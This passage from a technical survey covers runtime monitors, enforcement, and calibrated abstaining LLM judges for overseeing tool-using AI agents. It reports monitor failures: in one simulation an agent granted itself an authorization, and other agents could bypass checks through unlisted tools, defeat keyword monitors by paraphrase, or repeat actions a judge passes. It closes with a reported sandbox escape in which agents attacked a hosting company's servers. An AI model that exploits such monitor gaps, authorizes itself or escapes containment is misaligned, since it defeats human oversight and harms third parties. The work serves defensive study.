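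The same four words can have a different meaning. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses "presumably violated" when the judgment rests on a heuristic, such as a keyword match, instead of a definite fact. More events would not resolve that doubt, though a better detector might. Anyone who connects such a monitor to an escalation rule needs to know which meaning applies.

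Other work deals with events that the monitor misses or records incorrectly. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that a standard monitor treats a missing report as a negative one. In their example, a rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste, and "no cut reported" counts as "no cut" even if the camera failed. They give each fact two signals, one for "true" and one for "false", so that the absence of both means "unknown", though this makes more verdicts inconclusive.

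Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, study which rules can still be checked reliably when a channel loses, repeats, reorders or corrupts events. Suppose the rule is "never send after reading a secret" and the channel only loses events. If the log shows a secret read followed by a send, both happened in that order, so the rejection is correct. Lost events can make the checker miss violations of this rule, but can't make it report false ones. For "never delete without prior approval", however, losing the approval makes a permitted deletion look like a violation.

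No monitor can tell a faulty run from a normal one if both produce exactly the same visible events. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example of a system whose errors leave no trace. It also describes a system in which every error eventually shows but may take arbitrarily long to do so. A monitor for that system always reaches the correct verdict eventually, but may reach it too late.

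### Stopping the agent in time

A verdict of "false" is of little use if the upload has already leaked the secret. An enforcing monitor therefore checks each event before it takes effect and blocks any that would complete a bad prefix.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider analyzed monitors whose only power is to stop the system, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation shows up in some bad prefix. One of his examples was a ban on sending messages after reading a file. These monitors can't enforce "eventually finish the task", because stopping an agent doesn't finish its task. They also can't enforce some safety properties. The ten-minute deadline makes the rule about requests checkable, but stopping the system can't enforce it, because the passing of time violates the rule and a monitor can't block that.

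Monitors with more powers can enforce more policies. In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker analyzed monitors that can also suppress or insert events. Such a monitor could hold back a payment until the approval arrives and then release it.

Another arrangement hands over control instead of stopping. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha described a system run by a complex controller, with a monitor that switches to a simple, well-understood controller when the system is about to leave the range from which the simple one can recover. The monitor has to switch before any rule is broken. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the older control laws of the 747. For a coding agent, the simple controller could revoke the agent's credentials and restore the last snapshot of the disk, but the monitor would have to step in before the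 agent could delete the snapshots. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email, so the monitor has to block the sending itself.

Some rules about finishing a task can be checked at the planning stage instead of at runtime. In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes its whole plan as a restricted program, and a static check tests every path through it before any tool runs. The check can reject a plan that could end without resolving or escalating a security ticket. Because it treats tool calls as black boxes, it can show that the plan always reaches the call that closes the ticket, but not that the call succeeds.

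### Monitors for language-model agents

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a financial transaction above some threshold, the system prompts the user to confirm it. Kekatos and colleagues group it with tools that inspect one call at a time and so cannot catch violations that arise only from a sequence of calls.

Later systems keep a history. Agent-C, from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), records each tool call with its inputs and outputs and tests whether adding the proposed call would break a rule, such as "authenticate the user before opening the account". If it would, the system goes back and has the model generate a compliant call. Nikolaou and colleagues describe TemporalGuard, by Cohen and colleagues (2026), which checks conversations against rules about earlier events. Where several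 agents work together, no single agent sees every event, so *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) limits each rule to the events visible to the agent making the choice. A proof in Lean shows that its monitor is correct.

Many of these rules depend only on past events, which avoids much of the trouble with inconclusive verdicts. The verdict on "never send after reading a secret" stays open for as long as the agent complies, but a pipeline only needs to determine whether the current send is allowed, and the history is enough to decide that immediately. However, rules about the past can't require that something good eventually happen. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot express "the casualty must reach a surgical facility".

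Their study, which gives the most detailed figures, simulates an agent that plans medical evacuations for an army. One rule lets an aircraft launch only if clearance and launch authority came within a set time. If the casualty is urgent, the launch must also come within an hour of the report. Another rule lets the agent share a patient's record only after somebody has authorized it for that patient and that recipient. One monitor checks order and timing, a second checks locations, and a third checks text. The system tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the monitors' combined verdict allows it.

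| Setup | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) | Harmless runs refused (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 9 | 0 |
| Guard that inspects single calls | 6 | 3 |
| Order and timing only | 7 | 0 |
| All three monitors, blocking "presumably violated" | 0 | 0 |

The guard without memory did badly on both misses and false alarms, because it had no record of earlier authorizations. The full system also made no errors on 400 randomized scenarios in each of two domains, so the upper end of the 95% interval for its miss rate is 1.8%. However, Kekatos and colleagues designed the attacks themselves, and they concede that a suite designed against a specification "will flatter it".

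The monitors took an average of 5.2 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to produce the call. Their main drawback is lost work. In 400 simulated missions, a planner that ignored the release rules broke them 77% of the time without the monitors and never with them, but deliveries fell from 100% to 85%. Refusing was correct in the lost missions because no permitted destination was reachable. In a small test with a real language model, the monitors refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode even when nobody was attacking.

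The most instructive failures came from the agent's tools, not from the logic. Three tools bypassed the location check, so an agent could use them to copy a patient's record directly to a forbidden server. The agent could also call the tool that grants authorizations, and it granted itself one. Kekatos and colleagues fixed both faults, the second by recording who issued each authorization and ignoring those the agent issued. A monitor's trusted base therefore includes the full list of tools, and adding a tool can break the guarantee even if the rules stay the same.

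Public benchmarks offer little evidence on whether temporal rules help. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested formal monitors on AgentDojo and STAC, two collections of attacks on agents. The recorded runs contain hardly any approvals or timestamps, so the temporal rules could only flag risky types of action, and a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

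### Turning text into events

A monitor for "never send data outside after reading a secret" needs to receive "read" and "send" events. "Send" events are easy to identify because they correspond to particular tools. Identifying whether a file contains a secret requires examining its text, which no temporal logic can do. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) pairs a monitor that checks for a recent approval with one that checks the text of the outgoing report. The text monitor misses absent and expired approvals, and the approval monitor cannot detect a secret in the text.

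The text monitor of Kekatos and colleagues uses a fixed list of cue words, and they note that an attacker can defeat it by paraphrasing. A language model is the obvious replacement. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that language models are very effective at labeling individual facts, and its design leaves the reasoning about time to formal rules. This division of labor is sensible, but the learned component can mislabel facts and the monitor cannot correct it, so the monitor is sound only with respect to the labels.

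Even the list of events is hard to write for conversations. *SpecGuard* (2026), which monitors chats for attacks spread over several messages, describes how broad rules penalize harmless talk about sensitive subjects, while narrow ones miss attacks built from innocent-looking messages.

Translating the rule into a formula is a separate risk. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that language models tend to produce formulas that are well-formed but mean the wrong thing, which creates false assurance. Nikolaou and colleagues had a model choose requirements from a fixed vocabulary and let ordinary code build the formulas. All the formulas were well-formed, but the model identified the exact set of required actions for only 85 of 97 tasks.

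### The 500 actions that depend on history

Suppose the specification in the running example also forbids sending data outside after reading a secret. The static checker can certify an action that sends nothing, whatever happened before, but it has to abstain on most actions that send data. Say that this rule is the only reason for 500 of its 2,770 "cannot decide" results, and that 20 of those 500 actions would send data after a secret read. A monitor with an accurate history can decide all 500.

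| Result | Actions | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass: static checker | 6,930 | 6,930 | 0 | 0% |
| Pass: monitor | 480 | 480 | 0 | 0% |
| Reject: monitor | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Undecided: cannot decide | 2,270 | 2,230 | 40 | 1.8% |
| Undecided: timeout | 300 | 260 | 40 | 13.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 1.0% |

Joint coverage rises from 69.3% to 74.3%, leaving 2,570 actions for the fallback, of which 80 (3.1%) are harmful. If the component that recognizes secrets misses the ones behind 2 of the 20 harmful sends, the monitor passes those two sends, which then count as checked and never reach the fallback.

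## Judging with a learned model that may decline to answer

The static checker and the monitor leave 2,570 of the 10,000 actions undecided. Of these, 300 are timeouts, which need a separate rule. The other 2,270 include commands such as `python cleanup.py`, whose effect depends on a second program. A language model can read that program and estimate whether running it would violate the specification. It can also apply a rule as loose as "does what the user wanted", which no static analyzer can test. But any of its verdicts may be wrong, so it is not sound in either direction. It can abstain when its confidence is low, and tests on labeled cases can then limit how often its remaining verdicts are wrong.

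### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier combines a predictor f, which produces a verdict f(x) for an item x, with a rule g for releasing or withholding that verdict. Usually the rule compares a confidence score κ(x) with a threshold λ, so that g(x) = 1 (release) if κ(x) ≥ λ, and g(x) = 0 (abstain) otherwise. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define coverage Φ and selective risk R as follows:

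Φ = E[g(X)]

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ

Here E is the average over the items the judge will receive, Y is the correct answer, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one. If a judge releases 800 verdicts on 1,000 items and 16 of them are wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. With a stricter threshold, it might release 500 verdicts with 4 errors, giving 50% coverage and 0.8% selective risk.

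A stricter threshold helps only if wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. A standard measure of this is the chance that a random correct verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured it for four open-weight language models that judged which of two responses people would prefer. When the judges stated their confidence as a number, the result was between 0.45 and 0.50 on every dataset, so stated confidence was useless for deciding when to abstain. The probability the model assigned to its chosen answer did better, at 0.66 to 0.80.

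That probability can still be misleading because judges tend to favor a response based on its position. Badshah and colleagues therefore run each comparison in both orders and average the results. If a judge gives response A a 95% chance when A comes first and 35% when it comes second, the average is only 65%. Averaging raised the range to 0.69–0.82.

### Chow's rule

The right threshold depends on the losses assigned to errors and abstentions. Under Chow's rule, which dates back to 1957 work on character recognition, a classifier abstains when the expected loss of its best verdict exceeds the loss from abstaining.

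Let p be the probability that an action is harmful. Let M be the cost of passing a harmful action, B the cost of blocking a harmless one and A the cost of abstaining, and suppose correct verdicts cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

- pM for passing
- (1 − p)B for rejecting
- A for abstaining

Passing has a lower expected loss than abstaining if p < A/M, and rejecting has a lower expected loss than abstaining if p > 1 − A/B. The judge should abstain when p is between those two thresholds. If A/M is at least 1 − A/B, there is no such range and the judge should always answer.

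Suppose a missed harmful action costs $1,000 on average, a blocked harmless one costs $20 in lost work, and an abstention costs $2 because a person then reviews the action. The judge should pass an action if p, the probability that it is harmful, is below 0.2%, reject it if p is above 90%, and otherwise abstain. For an action with p = 1%, passing costs $10 on average, rejecting costs $19.80, and abstaining costs $2.

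When both kinds of error cost 1 and an abstention costs c, the rule simplifies, and the judge answers only if its preferred verdict has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example c = 0.2, where the judge answers above 80%, whether the probability is 88% or 96%. The estimates therefore need to be accurate only around the thresholds. This helps little in the $1,000 example, where the judge has to distinguish a 0.1% chance of harm from a 1% chance.

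Chow's rule is optimal only if p is the true probability, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that this probability cannot be known exactly in practice. If an overconfident judge assigns a 0.1% probability of harm to actions that are harmful 1% of the time, the rule passes them at an expected cost of $10 each, even though a review would have cost $2. The cost of a missed harm is also hard to estimate when one mistake can wipe a user's profile.

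Instead of assigning a penalty to errors, a designer can limit selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyzes both alternatives and the penalty-based version. A limit on risk suits oversight better because an auditor can test whether the judge stays within it.

### Putting a guarantee on the threshold

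The test uses a calibration set, which is a collection of items with known answers, drawn in the same way as the items the judge will meet. For a given threshold, let n be the number of calibration items on which the judge gives a verdict and k the number of wrong verdicts. The observed error rate k/n may be low by luck. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, allows for this by finding the highest true error rate that is still compatible with the result:

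r⁺ = the largest r for which P(Bin(n, r) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Bin(n, r) is the number of errors in n independent verdicts that are each wrong with probability r. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

If the judge's true error rate is r, the probability that it makes no errors in n judged cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim an error rate under 1% with 95% confidence, the designer needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 cases without an error. A claim of under 0.1% takes 2,995. If the judge makes one error, the 1% claim takes 473 cases instead of 299. These figures count only cases on which the judge gave a verdict, so at 50% coverage the designer has to label about twice as many.

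If a designer tests 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, the chance that a bad threshold passes by luck can be far above 5%. Splitting the 5% among the thresholds would fix this, but it would make each test much harder to pass.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the split. The designer tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last one that passed. The designer can end up with a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But the sequence has to start at a threshold that produces enough verdicts, because one with only 50 can't pass a test that requires 299.

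### "Trust or Escalate" and its successors

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied this method to language models that choose between two responses. They arranged three judges in a cascade, from cheapest to most expensive: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each judge had its own confidence threshold, and an item moved to the next judge only if the current one's confidence was below its threshold. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence was also too low, the system abstained.

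Confidence was the average of the same model's probabilities across five prompts, each with five examples of a different person's past preferences. It was low when the simulated people disagreed.

In one experiment, Jung and colleagues had the judges compare summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people. They calibrated on 500 examples, allowed a 10% chance of missing that target, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

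| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo answers when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, with the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the exact bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The figure in the third row is only 47.5% because the threshold was set without a margin for sampling error. A threshold that only just meets the target on the calibration set misses it on new data about half the time. The cascade had almost the same coverage and met the target in 90.8% of runs, close to the 90% that the method guarantees.

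The cascade also tended to abstain on items that people found harder to agree on. In a separate test on chatbot conversations, people agreed with one another 90.2% of the time on the items it judged and 81.5% of the time on those it left open. But abstention doesn't help if the people who labeled the calibration set share a mistake, because the guarantee covers only agreement with them.

The models in that study are now obsolete, and later work has used newer judges and changed the method. Badshah and colleagues' *SCOPE* uses a weaker guarantee that needs fewer cases. For an error limit α, each correct verdict on the calibration set counts −α and each wrong one counts 1 − α, and the total must be −1 or lower. With α = 1% and no errors, 100 judged cases are enough, compared with 299 for the exact bound. However, the error limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets the designer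 might have drawn, so the error rate at a particular threshold can exceed it. An operator who calibrates a judge once and then relies on it has good reason to use the exact bound, even though it needs more cases. At a 10% error limit, *SCOPE*'s coverage ranged from 25% for the weakest judge on its hardest dataset to 98% for a stronger judge on an easier one.

A judge with low confidence can also look for more evidence. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had Qwen3 and Llama models judge whether answers to factual questions were correct. If a judge was unsure, it searched the web and tried again under a second threshold, abstaining only if it was still unsure. At a 20% error limit, this raised one judge's coverage on a set of search-engine questions from 7% to 82%. At a 5% limit, no judge covered more than 21% of any dataset, and many covered almost nothing.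 Another language model produced the correctness labels by comparing each answer with a reference, so any mistakes in those labels affect the measured error rates.

Their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure searches for the best pair. With 1,000 calibration items, there can be up to a million pairs. If the designer splits the allowed 5% chance of a false claim among all of them, claiming an error rate under 5% requires 328 verdicts without an error instead of 59. Badshah and colleagues report a corrected variant of this kind alongside their main results.

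Choosing from a longer list is harder than choosing between two responses. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's confidence becomes a less reliable guide as the number of candidates grows from 5 to 20, because the judge has to spread its probability over more options. The paper's system first makes a shortlist that contains the best candidate with high probability, then picks from it or abstains. This approach would matter for a judge that has to choose the safest of several plans. The two guarantees multiply, so 90% at each stage gives 81% overall, and the combined guarantee also requires an assumption about how the stages interact.

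The most discouraging result comes from *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which retested the original recipe with a cascade of newer judges: Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. The target was 85% agreement, and the recipe was again allowed to miss it in 10% of runs. It met the target in about 90% of runs on two datasets, but in only 73.6% on a third and 46.9% on a fourth, which consists of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A confidence score trained for the task raised the 46.9% to 51.6%.

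Jin and colleagues blame confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fixed-sequence testing is valid for any order of thresholds chosen in advance, so a poor order should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. Whatever the cause, a designer should check a calibrated threshold on fresh data before relying on it.

GPT-OSS-120B, the largest judge in these studies, is well behind the best models of late 2026. A better judge should reach higher coverage at the same error limit, but the designer would need just as many labeled cases to prove it.

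### Why harmful items need their own guarantee

These guarantees all limit an average error rate, which has the same flaw as the accuracy figure for Amazon's checks. When harm is rare, a judge that passes everything scores well. If 1% of actions are harmful, that judge has an error rate of 1% and, with enough calibration cases, would be certified as having "under 2% error with 95% confidence".

A useful judge can have a higher error rate than one that passes everything. Suppose a batch of 10,000 actions includes 100 harmful ones, and a judge catches 90 of them but wrongly rejects 2% of the 9,900 harmless ones. It makes 10 + 198 = 208 errors, an error rate of 2.1%. A judge that passes everything makes 100 errors, an error rate of 1%.

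Judges that agree with humans at similar rates can also err in opposite directions. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, a DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers to questions. DeepSeek's verdicts matched human labels 91.4% of the time, and Claude's matched 90.0% of the time. But DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected. In an oversight pipeline, DeepSeek's errors would mostly be false alarms and Claude's would mostly be misses.

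The designer should therefore calibrate on harmful and harmless items separately. For harmful items, the guarantee has the form "with 95% confidence, the judge passes fewer than 1% of harmful actions". By the same arithmetic, the judge must pass none of 299 harmful cases to meet it. Unlike an average error rate, this guarantee still holds if harmful actions become more or less common, as long as the kinds of harm stay the same.

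Harmful cases are hard to find. If 1% of actions are harmful, collecting 299 harmful ones at random requires labeling about 29,900 actions. A claim of under 0.1% requires labeling about 300,000. Writing harmful cases deliberately takes much less work, but the guarantee then covers only harm that resembles what the team thought of.

### Learners that are never wrong when they answer

A more ambitious aim is a learned checker that makes no errors on the items it judges. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, called a learner reliable if the program it produces answers "Yes" only on positive cases, "No" only on negative ones, and "I don't know" otherwise. A learner whose program always answers "I don't know" is reliable, so they also required the learner to be useful, meaning that, with high probability, its program abstains on only a small share of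 cases. In their example, a program learns who counts as a dependent for income tax, and may abstain on a great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died.

The learner keeps every rule that fits the examples seen so far and answers only if all of those rules agree. Suppose an action is harmful if it deletes more than some unknown number of files, and the learner has seen that deleting 40 files is harmless and deleting 90 is harmful. Every rule that fits these examples classifies deleting 25 files as harmless and deleting 120 as harmful, so the learner answers in both cases. For 60 files the rules disagree, so it abstains. The true rule is always among those that remain, so any answer on which they all agree must be correct.

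El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy that is never wrong can have higher coverage. If there are finitely many possible rules, the share of abstentions shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples. But in the worst case, the number of examples needed grows with the number of possible rules, while for an ordinary learner that tolerates a few errors it grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. For a million possible rules, these factors are 1,000,000 and about 14.

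With infinitely many possible rules, coverage cannot be guaranteed in general. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a case in which any never-wrong learner of linear rules, which classify by a weighted sum of features, has to abstain on everything. Simple thresholds are an exception. After 999 random examples, the next item has at most a 2 in 1,000 chance of falling in the gap around the threshold, because only two of the 1,000 items, the nearest to the threshold on each side, can fall in the gap left by the other 999.

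The learner is guaranteed to make no errors only if the true rule is among those it considers and every label is correct. Suppose the true limit is 60 files, and somebody mistakenly labels a deletion of 50 files as harmful. The learner discards the true rule and from then on rejects a deletion of 55 files with complete certainty. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) handles noisy labels by setting a weaker goal. Its learner matches the performance of the best available rule on the items it judges, but that rule may itself make errors.

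A judge built on a language model meets neither assumption, because nobody can list the rules it might have learned and people often disagree about what a user wanted. Never-wrong learning is realistic only for narrow, well-defined questions, such as whether a command's options belong to a known safe set.

### Inputs that change or that an adversary chooses

A calibrated threshold depends on new items resembling the calibration items, though moderate changes may do little damage. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from one group of chatbots and tested on responses from others, the cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, and error rates stayed below the limits even though the search results had changed a great deal.

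An adversary is a different matter. If an agent finds one harmful action that the judge passes with high confidence, it can propose that action again and again, and the measured average no longer means anything. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, make this point about spammers and image filters. They show that a classifier can still have useful guarantees against arbitrary inputs if it may abstain and can examine a batch of unlabeled new items before committing itself. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

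1. Train a classifier on the labeled examples.
2. Look for another classifier that mostly agrees with it on those examples but often disagrees with it on the new batch.
3. Abstain on every item where the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier exists.

Step 2 detects suspicious clusters of near-identical items. The algorithm makes few errors on the new batch and rarely abstains on normal items. It can't guarantee few abstentions on the new batch, since all of it might be unlike anything seen before.

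Protection against arbitrary inputs takes many more examples. Let d be the VC dimension of the set of possible classifiers, which is the largest number of items that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error rate with n examples is √(d/n), compared with d/n when new items resemble old ones. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, that is 1% instead of 0.01%. The guarantee also requires the whole batch in advance, but a pipeline has to decide on most actions one at a time. A daily review of past actions could still use the method to find an exploit that the judge had been passing.

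The later paper *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) considers items that arrive one at a time, and lets an adversary insert any items it likes among the normal ones. Every wrong verdict counts against the learner, but abstentions count only on normal items. A learner that is never wrong stays that way even with an adversary, because the argument that it makes no errors does not depend on where the items come from. For the rule about the number of deleted files, it would abstain on at most about 18 of 10,000 normal items.

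For less convenient rules the trade-off is severe. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) works out its exact form. If the learner knows what normal items look like, then over 10,000 items with d = 1 it can make at most 32 mistakes and an average of at most two needless abstentions. If it doesn't know, and the adversary has fixed its items in advance, then over T items it can achieve about T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) needless abstentions for any α from 0 up to 1. For some sets of rules, no learner can do better. Ignoring constants, over 10,000 items with d = 1 the learner can achieve 100 mistakes and 100 needless abstentions, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 needless abstentions.

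These results are too optimistic for a real pipeline. They assume that the learner finds out the correct answer at least whenever it gives a verdict, but a pipeline that passes a harmful action may not detect the harm for months, if ever. They also assume that some rule in the set is exactly right. An agent that adapts to the judge's past verdicts is harder to handle than an adversary with a fixed plan, and the known guarantees against it are weaker.

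### Whether language models abstain when they should

Instead of applying a threshold, a designer could tell a judge to answer "cannot tell" when appropriate. Evidence on whether language models do this comes mainly from question answering. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model can't score well by abstaining on everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists six reasons a question may be unanswerable: missing context, an answer nobody knows, a false premise, a subjective matter, an ambiguous intent, or an answer that has changed since the model's training.

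Several of these have close parallels in judging actions. `rm -rf "$DIR/build"` lacks context if the judge can't see the value of `DIR`, and "clean up the old branches" is ambiguous if nobody has said which branches are old.

*AbstentionBench* found that the leading models of 2025 struggled on most of its datasets and that larger models did no better. Training models to reason at length made their answers more accurate but made them worse at abstaining. These models often gave a definite answer when they should have asked for clarification or pointed out a false assumption. Models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are out of date, but *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* still treats abstention as something that requires special training.

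*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had internal signs of whether a problem was solvable, yet did not abstain on the unsolvable ones. Similarly, *SCOPE* found that a judge's probabilities were informative but its stated confidence was not. A pipeline should therefore estimate the judge's confidence from its probabilities, internal activity or agreement across repeated runs, rather than rely on the judge to say when it is unsure.

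### The 2,270 actions left for the judge

In the running example, suppose the judge receives the 2,270 actions that the static checker and the monitor could not decide, and 40 of them are harmful. It passes 1,786, rejects 50 and abstains on 434.

| Result | Actions | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass: static checker | 6,930 | 6,930 | 0 | 0% |
| Pass: monitor | 480 | 480 | 0 | 0% |
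| Reject: monitor | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Pass: judge | 1,786 | 1,784 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Reject: judge | 50 | 22 | 28 | 56% |
| Undecided: judge abstains | 434 | 424 | 10 | 2.3% |
| Undecided: timeout | 300 | 260 | 40 | 13.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 1.0% |

The judge's coverage is 80.9%, and its selective risk is 1.3% (24 errors in 1,836 verdicts). Passing all 2,270 actions would have given an error rate of 1.8%, so on this measure the judge is barely better than no judge. The results for the 40 harmful actions are more informative. The judge rejected 28, left 10 open and passed 2.

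A judge that passes 2 of 40 harmful actions has an observed miss rate of 5%. With only 40 cases, the exact binomial bound lets an auditor claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is under 15%. To collect the 299 harmful cases needed for a 1% claim, the auditor would have to label about 17,000 actions that reach the judge, and it would take about 75,000 proposed actions to produce that many.

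An overall coverage figure can also hide differences between groups of users. Suppose 270 of the 2,270 actions come from developers who write their comments and file names in a language that the judge reads poorly. If the judge settles 1,700 of the other 2,000 actions but only 136 of these 270, coverage is 85% for the larger group and 50% for the smaller, but still 80.9% overall. The smaller group waits for a person, or has its work blocked, more than three times as often. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an unbalanced distribution of abstentions can itself be harmful, and recommend collecting more varied training data in such cases, even at greater expense. A designer can also calibrate a separate threshold for each group, but each group then needs its own 299 cases.

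## Deciding what a timeout means

The static checker timed out on 300 actions, of which 40 (13.3%) are harmful, compared with 10 (2.3%) of the 434 actions on which the judge abstained. A timeout leaves the action undecided, but the action must eventually run or not run, so somebody has to choose a rule for timeouts in advance.

### Why a checker gives no verdict

A timeout is only one reason for a missing verdict, and different reasons call for different responses.

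| Reason | Example | Would more time help? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker finished without an answer | The path to delete comes from outside the script | No | Supply the missing fact or use another kind of checker |
| The checker reached a time or size limit | The script has too many possible paths | Perhaps | Rerun with a larger limit or ask for a simpler script |
| The checker crashed or never started | Its settings name a model that doesn't exist | No | Repair the checker and run it again |
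| The checker could not read the item | A quotation mark is never closed | No | Return the item to the agent |

Items that the checker can't read need some care. If its parser rejects a script that the computer's own shell would accept, the script is valid and could still do damage.

A 2026 bug in Z3, a widely used solver, came from confusing two of these reasons. Z3 can split a problem into pieces and work on them in parallel. When a piece came back undecided, the new parallel code treated it as having reached its effort limit, so it raised the limit and tried again. But some pieces were undecided because Z3's method for that kind of formula is incomplete, and extra effort could not decide them. In one test, which checked whether two functions can differ, Z3 should have returned "unknown" and given the incomplete method as the reason. Instead it ran until it hit a 20-second limit, and the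 result was recorded as "timeout", which would have led anyone who trusted the record to give the solver more time.

Logs should therefore record the reason for each abstention, along with the limit in force and the checker's version. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks already distinguish these reasons. A sudden rise in crashes suggests an outage, while a rise in timeouts from one agent suggests that it has started writing scripts that are hard to check. In the running example, the static checker's timeouts are also harmful about six times as often as its "cannot decide" results, a difference that would be lost if the log recorded only "abstained".

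### What a budget does to an answer

Many checkers work by searching. A fuzzer searches for an input that makes a program misbehave, and a certifying checker searches for a proof that no such input exists. In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) prove how a limit on the search affects what its result means.

Let a be a problem, w a candidate answer, and R(a, w) a test of the candidate that always finishes. A proposer, which can be a language model, suggests candidates one after another. The search tests at most b(a) of them, where b(a) is the budget. It answers "found" as soon as a candidate passes, and "not found" if all b(a) candidates fail. Then:

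- "Found" is always right, because the candidate that passed is itself the evidence.
- "Not found" is wrong on infinitely many problems, provided that no algorithm can determine for every problem whether it has an answer.

Suppose "not found" were wrong on only finitely many problems. A program could then look those problems up in a table and run the search on all the others. It would always finish with the right answer, but no such program can exist, so "not found" must be wrong on infinitely many problems.

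This argument assumes only that a computer can run the proposer. A better model finds more answers within the same budget, but infinitely many wrong "not found" results remain. Without a budget, a search that eventually tries every candidate will find an answer whenever there is one, but it will run forever when there is none.

The proposition gives no error rate, and the infinitely many mistakes could all concern programs that nobody would write. A team can measure the rate on real actions, but "not found" is then statistical evidence, like a verdict from a learned judge, not a guarantee. The proposition also doesn't apply if somebody knows in advance how many candidates the checker needs to try. If a script's only input is a choice among twelve files, a checker can try all twelve, and "not found" is then correct.

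### Why an exploit is easier to show than safety

The same limit applies whether the checker is searching for harm or for safety:

| Search for | If found | If not found within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| An input that makes the script delete an outside file | The script is harmful, so reject it | No conclusion |
| A proof that no input does this | The script is safe, so pass it | No conclusion |

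One working exploit proves that a program is unsafe, and anyone can confirm the exploit by running it. A safe program must be safe on every input and for any number of steps, so passing a finite list of tests can't prove safety unless the list is known to be complete. Logicians write Σ1 for statements of the form "there is an example" and Π1 for statements of the form "every case passes", which explains Kang and Kim's title. A proof can cover every case at once, usually through an invariant like the one in the digit-reversing program. Searching for both an exploit and a proof leaves fewer items undecided than either search alone, but some will remain because some safe programs have no safety proof in the checker's formal system.

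Kang and Kim apply this to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. The agents chained previously unknown vulnerabilities and got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its production servers. OpenAI's earlier tests had amounted to a "not found" because they had failed to find a way out, and the agents needed only one.

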